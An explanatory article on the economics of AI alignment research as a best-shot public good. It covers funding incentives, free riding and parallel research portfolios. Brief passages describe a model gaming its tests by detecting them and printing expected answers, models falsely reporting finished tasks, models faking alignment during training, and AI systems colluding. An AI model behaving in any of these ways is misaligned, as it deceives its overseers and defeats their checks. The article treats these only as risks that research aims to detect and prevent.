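# Alignment research as a best-shot public good and the sharing of safety breakthroughs

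## The claim that one alignment breakthrough would serve everyone

In economics, a best-shot public good is a benefit that everyone can share and whose amount depends only on the largest single contribution to it. Knowledge of how to make a vaccine is a common example, because once one laboratory has the recipe, other countries can use it without repeating the search. Some analysts of artificial intelligence (AI) think that alignment and interpretability, two fields of research into making AI systems safe, have the same structure. They argue that if one team finds a method that makes advanced systems safe and publishes it, everyone benefits, so funders should concentrate their money and researchers should share their results openly.

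### Alignment and interpretability

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. The difficulty starts with how developers build modern systems. Programmers can explain each line of an ordinary program they write, but a modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by training, an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. That measure only approximates what the developers want. For example, if they train a model to write software and score it by whether the software passes a set of tests, the model can earn the same high score by writing correct code or by writing code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. An engineer who reads a short program will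 notice this trick, but researchers want a training method that rules out such tricks even when the work is too long or difficult for anyone to check.

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A developer can print every parameter of a model and every intermediate number in a calculation, but these numbers explain very little by themselves. Interpretability researchers look for structure in them, such as a pattern that appears whenever the model handles a particular concept. One of their goals is to detect false reports, such as when a model reports that it has finished a task while its internal calculations represent the task as unfinished. A reliable detector for this mismatch would also help with alignment, because developers could find faults in a model whose outward behaviour looks perfect.

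### Public goods and the ways contributions combine

In economics, a public good is non-rival (one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from enjoying it). The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of star-gazing in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from anyone else's, and if a town cuts its light pollution, everyone there sees more stars, including residents who paid nothing towards the new street lamps. Economists call those residents free riders because they enjoy a public good while leaving others to pay for it.

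Safety research fits this definition only in part. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and several partner organisations, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues distinguish the inputs of the research from its output. Computing power, funding and specialised staff are rival and excludable, since a researcher who works for one laboratory is not working for another. The resulting knowledge often behaves like a public good. They expect a new interpretability technique to influence practice across the field eventually, even if intellectual property law restricts it for a time, partly because AI safety researchers tend to publish openly. They also describe club goods, such as academic journals, which are non-rival but excludable. A safety method that a company keeps to itself is close to a club good, and it becomes a public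 good when the company publishes it.

Public goods differ in how separate contributions combine into a total, a rule called the aggregation technology. Early writers assumed that contributions simply add up in every case, as Brown and Susskind (2020) recount in *International cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out alternatives to the sum in a 1983 paper. He called the rule the "social composition function", and used the name again in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to that paper.

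Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three main rules with the walls of a city. Suppose three crews put in 2, 5 and 9 units of work. If they all strengthen the same wall, and the city's safety depends on its overall strength, their efforts add up to 16. If each crew builds one stretch of the wall, and attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, the city gets 2 units of protection, however much more the other crews do. If each crew builds a complete wall of its own, and only the highest one matters, the city gets 9.

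In the table, *X* is the amount of the good available to everyone, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the separate contributions. The third column gives Barrett's names for the same three cases, from *Why cooperate?* (2007).

| Kind of good | Amount supplied | Barrett's term | Example on a global scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ | Aggregate effort | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
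| Weakest-link | *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) | Weakest link | Eradicating a disease |
| Best-shot | *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) | Single best effort | Knowing how to make a polio vaccine |

The best place to send help depends on which rule applies. Suppose the city can pay for one more unit of work. Under summation, the total rises to 17 whichever crew gets the money. Under the weakest-link rule, the money helps only if it goes to the crew with 2 units. Under the best-shot rule, it helps only if it goes to the crew that already has 9. This is why people advise concentrating resources when only the best effort counts, since spending on the other crews is wasted unless one of them might overtake the leader.

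Real cases often mix the rules. To describe some of these, Hirshleifer ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results: *X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0, it gives the weakest-link rule. He used the formula for the range between those two, but putting all the weight on the largest contribution extends it to the best-shot rule. The best-shot claim about alignment is therefore a strong one, because it implies that the second-best result adds nothing to what the best one provides.

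A single problem can also involve several goods with different rules. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume, Barrett uses polio as an example. The March of Dimes, a private American organisation, funded the research behind both Jonas Salk's vaccine and Albert Sabin's, which were developed in the United States for American use and are now given around the world. The knowledge of how to make them was a best-shot good. It was also what Barrett calls a discrete good, meaning one that is supplied whole or not at all, because an incomplete recipe protects nobody. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because the disease survives as long as it circulates in any one country. Brown and Susskind similarly class the discovery of a COVID-19 vaccine as best-shot and the containment of the virus as weakest-link. They add that one country's discovery is enough to end the pandemic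 if that country shares it with all the others.

Some best-shot goods protect people without anyone else having to adopt them. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book, gives the example of a missile system that could divert an asteroid from the Earth. If one country builds it and it works, it protects people everywhere. A vaccine recipe protects people only after somebody makes the doses and injects them. A method for aligning AI models is more like the recipe, because it does nothing until a developer applies it to a model.

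### The claim in its published form

Several international groups described AI safety, or some part of it, as a global public good before the question of which of the three rules it follows was prominent in their statements.

In Venice in September 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, called for governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues compare that statement with three others from the same year and find that they refer to different goods. The Venice scientists meant safety protocols and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the same month, concerned scientific understanding of AI, and a Chinese working report of July 2024 concerned the capacity to govern it.

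Blomquist and colleagues set out three models, one for each aggregation rule. Their "aggregate efforts" model covers work that needs many contributors, such as setting common standards for assessing safety. They compare this work to controlling chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which needed both producing and consuming nations to take part, and warn that AI developers might otherwise move to places with lighter rules. Their weakest-link model is based on the idea that unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, so they favour basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI.

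The claim that one breakthrough would serve everyone rests on the "single best-shot" model, which covers solutions that can benefit everybody once somebody has developed them. Blomquist and colleagues write that the model might apply to fundamental advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification) or in robustness (reliable behaviour when inputs are unusual or hostile), which developers could implement widely after a single discovery. They write that this approach suggests "we should concentrate resources on key technical challenges" while making sure that the solutions can reach the whole world.

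Blomquist and colleagues present the three models as possible parts of one strategy, rather than recommending that funders back a few large projects. They want technical realities and political feasibility to guide the choice among the models. They state that they are not advocating specific policy measures, and finish with a list of research questions. The report has sixteen authors and includes a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

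Their examples are also narrower than alignment. Developers could use a better verification technique to prove that a system meets its specification and still be unsure what to write in the specification. The broader claim replaces formal verification with a more ambitious breakthrough, such as a training method that reliably produces aligned models or an interpretability tool that reliably exposes misaligned ones.

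### What the claim needs

The formula *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) gives the amount of a good that is available to everyone. The conclusion that one breakthrough would serve everyone also requires somebody to produce the breakthrough, release it and put it to use in every system that needs it. These steps depend on five conditions.

1. Someone pays for the research. At least one company, government or philanthropist has to bear the cost of a result that others may use for nothing. If the result arrives in a lump, as a vaccine recipe does, the funding also has to last until the work is complete.

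2. The money reaches an approach that works. The contributions in the formula are results, and a large budget can produce a poor one. Funders therefore need either to pick a successful line of research in advance or to back enough lines that one of them succeeds. A workable approach also has to exist.

3. Publication does no net harm. The team has to release its method in enough detail for others to use it, and the gain in safety has to outweigh any damage from the same information. One possible source of damage is capability spillover, an increase in what AI systems can do that results from research meant to make them safe.

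4. The result transfers, which means that the method continues to work on models other than the one its inventors used. Those include models from other companies and the more capable models that developers have yet to build. A polio vaccine meets the equivalent condition because human immune systems are much alike from one country to the next.

5. Everyone who needs the method adopts it. Adoption here means full and correct use in a developer's own systems, and it may carry an alignment tax: extra cost, delay or lost performance that the developer accepts in return for an aligned system. How many developers "everyone" includes depends on how much harm a single misaligned system could do. If one such system could endanger people everywhere, the discovery of the method would follow the best-shot rule and the protection it gives would follow the weakest-link rule, as with the polio vaccine and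 the eradication of polio.

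## Who pays when only the best effort counts

Everyone who might pay for a best-shot good has an incentive to free ride, and whoever does pay has no reason to consider how much the others gain. Economists have analysed both problems in simple models and in experiments, where volunteers playing for small sums of money struggled with them.

### How much a lone provider spends

Varian models a system that either works or fails. An actor chooses an effort *x*, at a cost of *c* per unit, and the system works with probability *P*(*x*). If it works, the actor receives a benefit worth *v*. Extra effort always raises the probability, but each unit raises it by less than the unit before. The actor's expected payoff is:

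*v* × *P*(*x*) − *c* × *x*

One more unit of effort raises the probability of success by roughly *P*′(*x*), the slope of the curve at *x*. An actor working alone therefore continues until the benefit of another unit, *v* × *P*′(*x*), falls to its cost, *c*.

Suppose *n* actors each value success at *v*. Only one of them should work, since only the best effort counts. That actor should continue until *n* × *v* × *P*′(*x*) = *c*, because each unit of effort benefits all *n* actors. If it considers only its own payoff, it will stop earlier.

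If *x* units of effort succeed with probability *P*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) and each unit costs 1, a lone provider who values success at *v* stops at *x* = ln *v*, where the probability of failure is 1/*v*. If ten companies each value success at 10, whichever of them provides the effort stops at ln 10, or 2.30 units, which gives a 90% chance of success. Together the companies value success at 100, so the best amount for the group is ln 100, or 4.61 units, which gives a 99% chance.

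| Effort by one company | Chance of success | Provider's payoff | Payoff of each other company | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 (best for the provider) | 90% | 6.70 | 9.00 | 87.70 |
| 4.61 (best for the group) | 99% | 5.29 | 9.90 | 94.39 |

The provider would lose 1.40 by continuing to 4.61, so it will not do so voluntarily. The other nine companies could pay it to continue. The extra 2.30 units would cost them about 0.26 each, and each would gain 0.90. The difficulty is collecting the money, because each of the nine would rather let the other eight pay.

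The shortfall grows with the number of beneficiaries. How much the provider spends depends only on its own *v*, so the chance of success stays at 90% whether ten companies benefit or a thousand. With a thousand, the best amount for the group would give a 99.99% chance. A company that values success at 1 or less spends nothing, because even the first unit costs at least as much as it brings in.

### Why each may wait for the other

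Varian states that in the best-shot case only the actor with "the highest benefit-cost ratio" (the largest *v*/*c*) will contribute. He treats this case as equivalent to summation, where the statement is correct. Suppose, under summation, that a small company values success at 10 and a large one at 20, with a unit cost of 1 for both. The large company wants a total of ln 20, or 3.00 units. If the small company provides 2.30, the large one adds the missing 0.70. The total is then more than the small company wants, so it cuts back, and the large company makes up the difference until it provides all 3.00 units.

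Under the best-shot rule, the large company cannot add to the small company's effort. To raise the best effort from 2.30 to 3.00, it has to pay for the full 3.00 itself, which leaves it with 20 × 0.95 − 3.00 = 16.0. If it relies on the small company instead, it receives 20 × 0.90 = 18.0, so it prefers to do nothing. The small company, with nobody else providing, does best by providing 2.30. Neither gains by changing its own choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Varian's outcome, in which the large company pays, is also an equilibrium.

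| Who pays | Small company's payoff | Large company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Small company provides 2.30 | 6.7 | 18.0 |
| Large company provides 3.00 | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |

So Varian's rule does not determine which company pays. Each company prefers the outcome in which the other pays, but if both wait for the other to pay, they get nothing.

This is a general feature of best-shot games. Cornes and Hartley (2007) prove in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that there is a separate equilibrium for every player whose preferred amount is large enough that nobody else would rather pay for more. The ten identical companies therefore have ten equilibria, each with a different sole provider. It is clear who will pay only when one actor values success far more than the rest. In the two-company example, the large company would have to value success at about 49, nearly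 five times as much as the small one, before it would pay regardless of what the small company offered.

Having more potential payers can make it more likely that nobody pays. Suppose that the ten identical companies decide at the same moment, without talking, whether to spend 2.30 or nothing. If they all follow the same rule, the only stable rule is for each to pay with a probability of about 14%. The chance that nobody pays is then 22%, and the chance that two or more pay and duplicate each other's work is 42%. With only two such companies, the chance that nobody pays is 7%.

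The order of moves can determine who provides the effort, though not always with the best result. If the large company moves first and commits to spending nothing, the small one has to provide 2.30 units and everyone gets a 90% chance of success. If the small company commits first, the large one provides 3.00 units and the chance is 95%. Varian therefore advises that, for the most reliable system, the actor with the lower benefit-cost ratio should move first.

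A transfer of income can also settle who pays. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two players each have an income of 8, and each one's payoff is the income they keep multiplied by the amount of the public good. The player who pays contributes 4 and ends with 4 × 4 = 16, while the other gets 8 × 4 = 32. If the player who expects to pay first gives 4 units of income to the other, the incomes become 4 and 12, and the only equilibrium is for the richer player to pay. That player contributes 6, and both players gain, with payoffs of 24 for the one who gave the income and 36 for the one who received it.

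### Best-shot games in the laboratory

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three aggregation rules on volunteers. When the players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. When the players submitted sealed bids and could not see each other's choices, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

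The economist David Levine describes an experiment with a best-shot game in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* The experimenters did not tell the players what their opponents could earn, but the players took turns moving first, so they could work out that both faced the same payoffs. The player who moved first more or less followed the theoretical prediction, contributing nothing and leaving the other player to contribute.

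In Prasnikar and Roth's *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy* (1992), the players instead kept the same position for all ten rounds and met a different opponent each time. A player could buy units of a shared project at 82 cents each, and both players then received the value of the larger purchase. Roth and Erev's *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995) reproduces the payoffs. The last two columns of this table can be calculated from the first three.

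| Units bought by one player | Value to each player | Cost to the buyer | Buyer's earnings | Combined earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.82 | $0.18 | $1.18 |
| 4 | $3.70 | $3.28 | $0.42 | $4.12 |
| 5 | $4.50 | $4.10 | $0.40 | $4.90 |
| 12 | $8.70 | $9.84 | −$1.14 | $7.56 |

A selfish player whose opponent has bought nothing will buy four units and earn 42 cents. If the opponent has bought even one unit, the player earns more by buying nothing. A player who moves first and understands this buys nothing and earns $3.70.

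Prasnikar and Roth told some pairs that both players had the same payoffs. According to Levine, no first mover in that group contributed anything in the last eight rounds. Other pairs knew only their own payoffs. In most of their games one player still bought four units and the other none, but in more than half of those the first mover paid. Levine points out that such a player can't discover the mistake, because after spending $3.28 they see the opponent spend nothing and never learn that the opponent would have paid if given the chance. Some did work it out, however. Roth and Erev report that by the tenth round the most common result in both groups was for the second mover to buy all four units.

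Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, compared a best-shot game with two summation games that used the same payoff table. In the best-shot game, theory predicted that the first mover would buy nothing and earn $1.14, and that the second would buy eight units and earn 35 cents. Over the last five of fourteen rounds, 61% of the best-shot games ended exactly that way. The equivalent figure was 17% in the summation game where players moved in turn, and 1% in the one where they moved at the same time.

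Andreoni and colleagues think that people reject a very unequal result when an alternative would narrow the gap and leave the worse-off player with more. Under summation, the players have such an alternative because they can split the cost equally. Under the best-shot rule, a second purchase is wasted, so the player who is already paying gains nothing if the partner pays too. Sharing the burden of a best-shot good therefore means giving money to the provider, as in Cornes and Hartley's example, but players in these experiments could not do that.

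The experiments are good evidence that people can settle who pays when the order of moves is fixed, the payoffs are common knowledge and they have ten or more rounds to practice. AI developers and governments have none of these advantages. Even the pairs that settled who would pay bought far too little. In Prasnikar and Roth's game, the predicted outcome of four units earned a pair $4.12, while twelve units would have earned them $7.56.

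### When one country will pay for everyone

Barrett is more optimistic about some best-shot goods. In Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, he imagines that a massive asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity unless somebody changes its orbit. He is confident that somebody would fund the effort, because even a single country would gain by paying for the whole project itself, without international cooperation. The only real limit would be whether engineers could do it.

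The model supports him. Suppose two countries each value success at 1,000 and the unit cost is still 1. A lone provider spends 6.91 and ends with about 992, while a free rider gets 999. Each would still prefer the other to pay, but the saving is now trivial compared with the loss if neither does. If they choose independently between spending 6.91 and spending nothing, the chance that both spend nothing falls below one in 20,000.

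In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett explains when countries will supply an all-or-nothing good. Let *C* be its cost and *B*₁ the benefit to the country that gains the most. If *B*₁ is greater than *C*, that country would gain even if it paid the whole cost, so somebody will probably supply the good. If *C* is greater than *B*₁ but smaller than the total benefit to all countries, no country will pay alone, although the world would be better off if one did. For instance, if a project costs 15 and would benefit each of ten countries by 10, its total benefit would be 100, but the countries would have to pool their money to get it.

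Barrett illustrates the condition with vaccines. Polio research met it because the United States alone stood to gain more than the work cost. No rich country stands to gain that much from a vaccine against a disease that occurs only in poor tropical countries. He cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of the world's research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the poorest people. Companies do not fill the gap, because they doubt that governments will keep a promise to pay them once the research is complete. But countries sometimes pool money for a project that none would fund alone, as they did for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

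### Who would pay for alignment research

If Barrett's condition holds for alignment, the payer is most likely to be a large state. The United States or China would lose an enormous amount in a catastrophe that killed or disempowered everyone, and either might gain by funding a solution alone at almost any plausible price. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's trajectory and engineers could estimate the cost of moving it, but nobody knows what a full solution to alignment would cost, and governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A state values prevention at the loss it would avoid multiplied by the probability it gives to that loss. A government that puts the probability at one in a thousand will therefore value the research at a hundredth of what a government that puts it at one in ten would. States' actual budgets may be quite different from what they have reason to spend.

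A state may also be the wrong actor to do the research. Varian notes that the actor with the highest benefit-cost ratio doesn't always have the lowest costs, and efficiency requires the cheapest provider to do all the work. Suppose a state values success at 40 and spends 2 per unit of research because it lacks the staff and the models, while an AI company values success at 10 and spends 1 per unit. If the state does the research itself, it buys 3.00 units for 6.0 and has a 95% chance of success. If it paid the company to do the amount that is best for the two combined, they would get 3.91 units for 3.9 and a 98% chance.

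Companies have commercial reasons to do some of this research without a subsidy. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that an aligned model is also a better product. Customers pay more for it, and the data from their use helps to train the next one. The same technique often improves both safety and the product. Developers have used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, both to improve summaries and to make models refuse harmful requests. Interpretability research can also pay for itself if it helps a company comply with laws that require it to explain automated decisions.

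Guest and colleagues give three reasons why these motives are weaker for the most severe risks. Competition pushes each developer to spend on whatever keeps it ahead of its rivals. Progress on severe risks is hard to see, whereas customers and standard tests quickly reveal whether a product has become more useful. And a developer may keep much of the value its systems create while bearing only a small share of the damage from a catastrophe. Guest and colleagues say they have not tried to measure these shares.

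In Varian's model, how much a developer spends on research depends heavily on how much of the value it captures. Two hypothetical research programmes are each worth 100 to the world. One makes models more helpful, and the developer captures 40 of that value. The other prevents a rare disaster, and the developer captures 2. With a unit cost of 1 and the same formula for success, the developer funds the helpfulness programme to a 97.5% chance of success and the disaster programme to 50%. If it captured only 1 from the disaster programme, it would not fund that programme at all.

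AI companies have motives besides profit. Guest and colleagues note that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were all founded, to varying degrees, out of concern about large-scale risks from AI. The people who run these companies would also suffer in a catastrophe, and may care about it more than their shareholders' interests alone would suggest. These motives are hard to weigh, because the companies also face the competitive pressure that Guest and colleagues describe.

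That leaves a role for governments and philanthropies that count benefits to other people as well as to themselves. Such a funder acts as though its *v* were the value to the whole world, so in the ten-company example it would fund 4.61 units. Guest and colleagues advise these funders to favour work that reduces large-scale risks the most relative to how much it improves the product, since they might otherwise pay for research that companies would have done anyway. Their examples include research on stopping AI systems from seeking more power than they need, and on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately build with a dangerous fault to study it. The best-shot rule strengthens their advice, because a grant is wasted if a company has already published something better.

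Alignment research can even do harm if it stops at the point that suits the developer. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem, in which a system becomes safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a company earns 5 if its system works, while a failure costs the company 10 and everyone else 90. At a 50% chance of failure, the company expects to lose money and does not release the system. If alignment research cuts the chance to 20%, the company expects to gain 2 and releases it, while everyone else expects to lose 18. The release is worthwhile for society as a whole only if the chance of failure is below about 5%.

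Varian's remedy for a similar problem is a fine. If the actor with the lowest costs must pay everyone else's losses whenever the system fails, it will choose the level of effort that is best for everyone. A fine of 90 would make the company in this example wait until the chance of failure was below 5%. However, a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to collect the money. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing instead, so a regulator could block a release that is riskier than society will accept.

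## One large bet or many: the mathematics of parallel research

Nobody knows which approach to alignment research will produce a breakthrough until somebody has tried it. So even if only the best result counts, a funder may do better by paying for several attempts than by giving all the money to one team.

### The best of several attempts

Suppose a research team's result is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. One team scores 50 on average. If two teams work independently, the better result averages 67. The best of four averages 80, and the best of nine averages 90. The funder could not have known beforehand which teams to leave out, even if the losing results look like waste afterwards.

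Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, analyse two teams with results *x*₁ and *x*₂, where society benefits only from the better one. They write the benefit as:

max(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₂ + max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0)

The last term is what the first team adds to the second team's result. It equals the first team's lead if that team finishes ahead, and zero otherwise. Its expected value is therefore above zero as long as the first team has some chance of finishing ahead. In the example above, adding a second team is worth 17 points on average, a third 8 and a fourth 5. The funder should stop adding teams when the next one would cost more than its expected contribution is worth.

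Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that parallel research is usually worthwhile when a problem is worth solving and the outcome is uncertain. They make an exception for increasing returns to scale, where one large project achieves so much more than several small ones that the funder should back only one.

### Nelson's fighter planes

The best-known early argument for parallel research is Nelson's *Uncertainty, learning, and the economics of parallel research and development efforts* (1961). Richard Nelson had worked at the RAND Corporation, which studied research policy for the US Air Force, and his example is a new fighter plane. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) sets out the numbers and criticises them.

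Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which engineers can finish for another $50 million in another 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good one if it has one. The table shows the average results, and its last column adds $1 million for each month the Air Force waits.

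| Strategy | Cost | Time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Two prototypes cost less overall than one. The second adds $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. Three prototypes cost slightly more than one and save almost a year. If each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, three is the best number.

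Scherer objects that Nelson left out the strategy in the last row, in which the Air Force builds one prototype, abandons it if the design is poor, and starts another. This strategy is the cheapest and the slowest. It would be the best in the table if a month's delay cost less than about half a million dollars.

A mixture of the two strategies often does better than either. In one of Scherer's calculations, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If a company makes all its attempts in one year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. If it can spread them over two years and stop after a success, it should plan for up to 174, which raises the chance to 83%. Adding the second year raises profits substantially, but adding a third or fourth raises them very little. Scherer also finds that the best number of parallel attempts rises with the value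 of a success and, for a given value, with the uncertainty about each attempt.

In alignment research, the harm from delay depends on how soon developers will build systems that need the new method. A funder who expects those systems within a few years has reason to support several approaches at once, while one who expects them in fifty years has time to try approaches in turn and learn from the failures.

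The leading approach can also change during the work. Scherer describes how American defence authorities supported five ways of producing material for the atomic bomb and continued four of them into production. In May 1942, each was expected to cost about $100 million. Their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, separation by centrifuge was among the favourites, but the engineers could not get it to work and the authorities cancelled the production plant within a year. A programme that had funded only centrifuges would have had to start again.

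*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), an earlier RAND memorandum, gives three conditions that favour parallel work: the advance is large, nobody is sure which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the complete system. Alignment research clearly meets the first two. It meets the third only if cheap experiments on small models are a good guide to what will work on large ones.

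### Dividing four units of money

A small example shows when a funder should divide a fixed budget. Four approaches to a problem have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being workable. An unworkable approach fails however much money it receives. If an approach is workable, *m* units of money produce a success with probability 1 − 0.5^*m*, so one unit gives a 50% chance, two give 75%, three give 87.5% and four give 93.8%.

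A funder who spends all four units on the first approach has a 0.4 × 0.938 = 37.5% chance of success. If the funder instead spends two units on each of the first two approaches, their chances of success are 30% and 22.5%. If the approaches are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.775 = 54.2%, so the chance of at least one success is 45.8%.

The table compares this and other splits under three assumptions. Each approach keeps the same overall chance of being workable throughout.

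| Units on each approach | All four independent | Exactly one is workable | Second can work only if first does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3, 0, 1, 0 | 41.5% | 45.0% | **41.5%** |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 45.8% | 52.5% | 35.6% |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | **46.5%** | **55.0%** | 40.4% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 41.9% | 50.0% | 38.0% |

When the approaches are independent, every split in the table beats the single bet, and the best one puts two units on the first approach and one each on the second and third. Splitting helps because each failure is evidence that the approach is unworkable. After one unwasted unit fails to produce a result, the chance that the first approach is workable falls from 40% to 25%, so the second approach, at 30%, becomes the better place for the next unit. If that also fails, the first approach is again the best choice, followed by the third. A funder who has time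 to proceed in this order and stop after a success still has a 46.5% chance of success but spends only 3.1 units on average.

Spreading the money helps even more if exactly one approach can work, because the failure of one approach then makes the others more likely to succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin note that basic research is sometimes like this, and nobody knows which method is the right one.

The opposite happens if the second approach can work only when the first does, perhaps because both depend on the same assumption about how models learn. The second approach then can't help when the first is hopeless, and the equal split between them falls to 35.6%, which is worse than the single bet. The funder can still improve on the single bet by moving one unit to the third approach. It is less likely to be workable than the second, but it is the better addition because it can succeed when the first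 can't.

A minimum size for useful projects can also justify a single bet. If a project needs at least three units to produce any result, a funder with four units can fund only one. The equal split then has no chance of success, while spending three units on the first approach gives a 35% chance and spending four gives 37.5%. But this argument weakens as the budget grows. With eight units, two projects of four units each have a 55.1% chance of at least one success if the approaches are independent, compared with 39.8% for one project of eight.

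### Why competing teams choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin show that when many companies and universities work on a problem, they may not spread out enough across the approaches on their own. In their model, the first team to succeed, or the one with the best result, takes the whole reward. Each team therefore wants to be the one that solves the problem, although society benefits equally whoever does.

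Suppose two teams compete for a prize worth 100 and share it equally if both succeed. Approach A has a 40% chance of working, approach B has an independent 24% chance, and any team on an approach that works will succeed. If both teams choose A, each has an expected prize of 20. A team that switched to B would expect 19.2, so neither team switches. Switching would lower a team's own expected prize by 0.8, but it would raise the other team's from 20 to 35.2 and the chance that at least one team solves the problem from 40% to 54.4%.

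Dasgupta and Maskin think that academics face the same pressure, because scientists reward whoever publishes a discovery first. They write that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". Their proof uses a simplified model of two identical teams, and they call the conclusion tentative. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* also finds that competing firms may duplicate too much of each other's work, although some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success.

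Competition can make each team spend too much. Teams in a race want to finish first, whereas the free riders in Varian's model benefit no matter who does the work. Alignment research may suffer from overspending, free riding, or both in different parts of the field.

### How independent the approaches to alignment are

The value of spreading money across alignment research therefore depends on whether the approaches would fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this for seven techniques:

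- **Human feedback** rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- **AI feedback** replaces many of those people with a model that follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate** has two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person break a hard task into easier ones for weaker models, and then trains a stronger model on the combined work.
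- **Representation engineering** finds the internal pattern that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and changes it.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

Dung and Mai list seven conditions that might defeat a technique. For each of the 49 pairs of technique and condition, they use published research to judge whether the condition gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failure. Their summary table marks 27 pairs as exposed and three as unclear.

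| Condition | Exposed techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the alignment tax | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
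| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

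Three of the techniques look almost like a single bet, because AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are exposed to the same six conditions, and human feedback is exposed to five of them. These three are also the easiest for developers to add to their usual training methods. Dung and Mai therefore warn against relying on them alone.

Other combinations, such as debate with representation engineering, look better. Debate might reveal that a model is only pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering could miss. Representation engineering does not depend on a human judge following the argument, as debate does. Only the last condition in the table defeats both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on whether developers can combine the two, because nobody has yet shown that debate works as part of training a leading general-purpose model.

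A shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of splitting the bet. In the four-unit example, suppose there is a 50% chance that some condition defeats all four approaches. If it does not hold, the approaches are independent and workable with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so their overall chances are the same as before. The best split, with three units on the first approach and one on the second, now succeeds 39.5% of the time. That is only two percentage points better than the single bet, compared with nine points when the approaches were fully independent. No split can do better than 50% unless somebody finds a way to remove the shared weakness.

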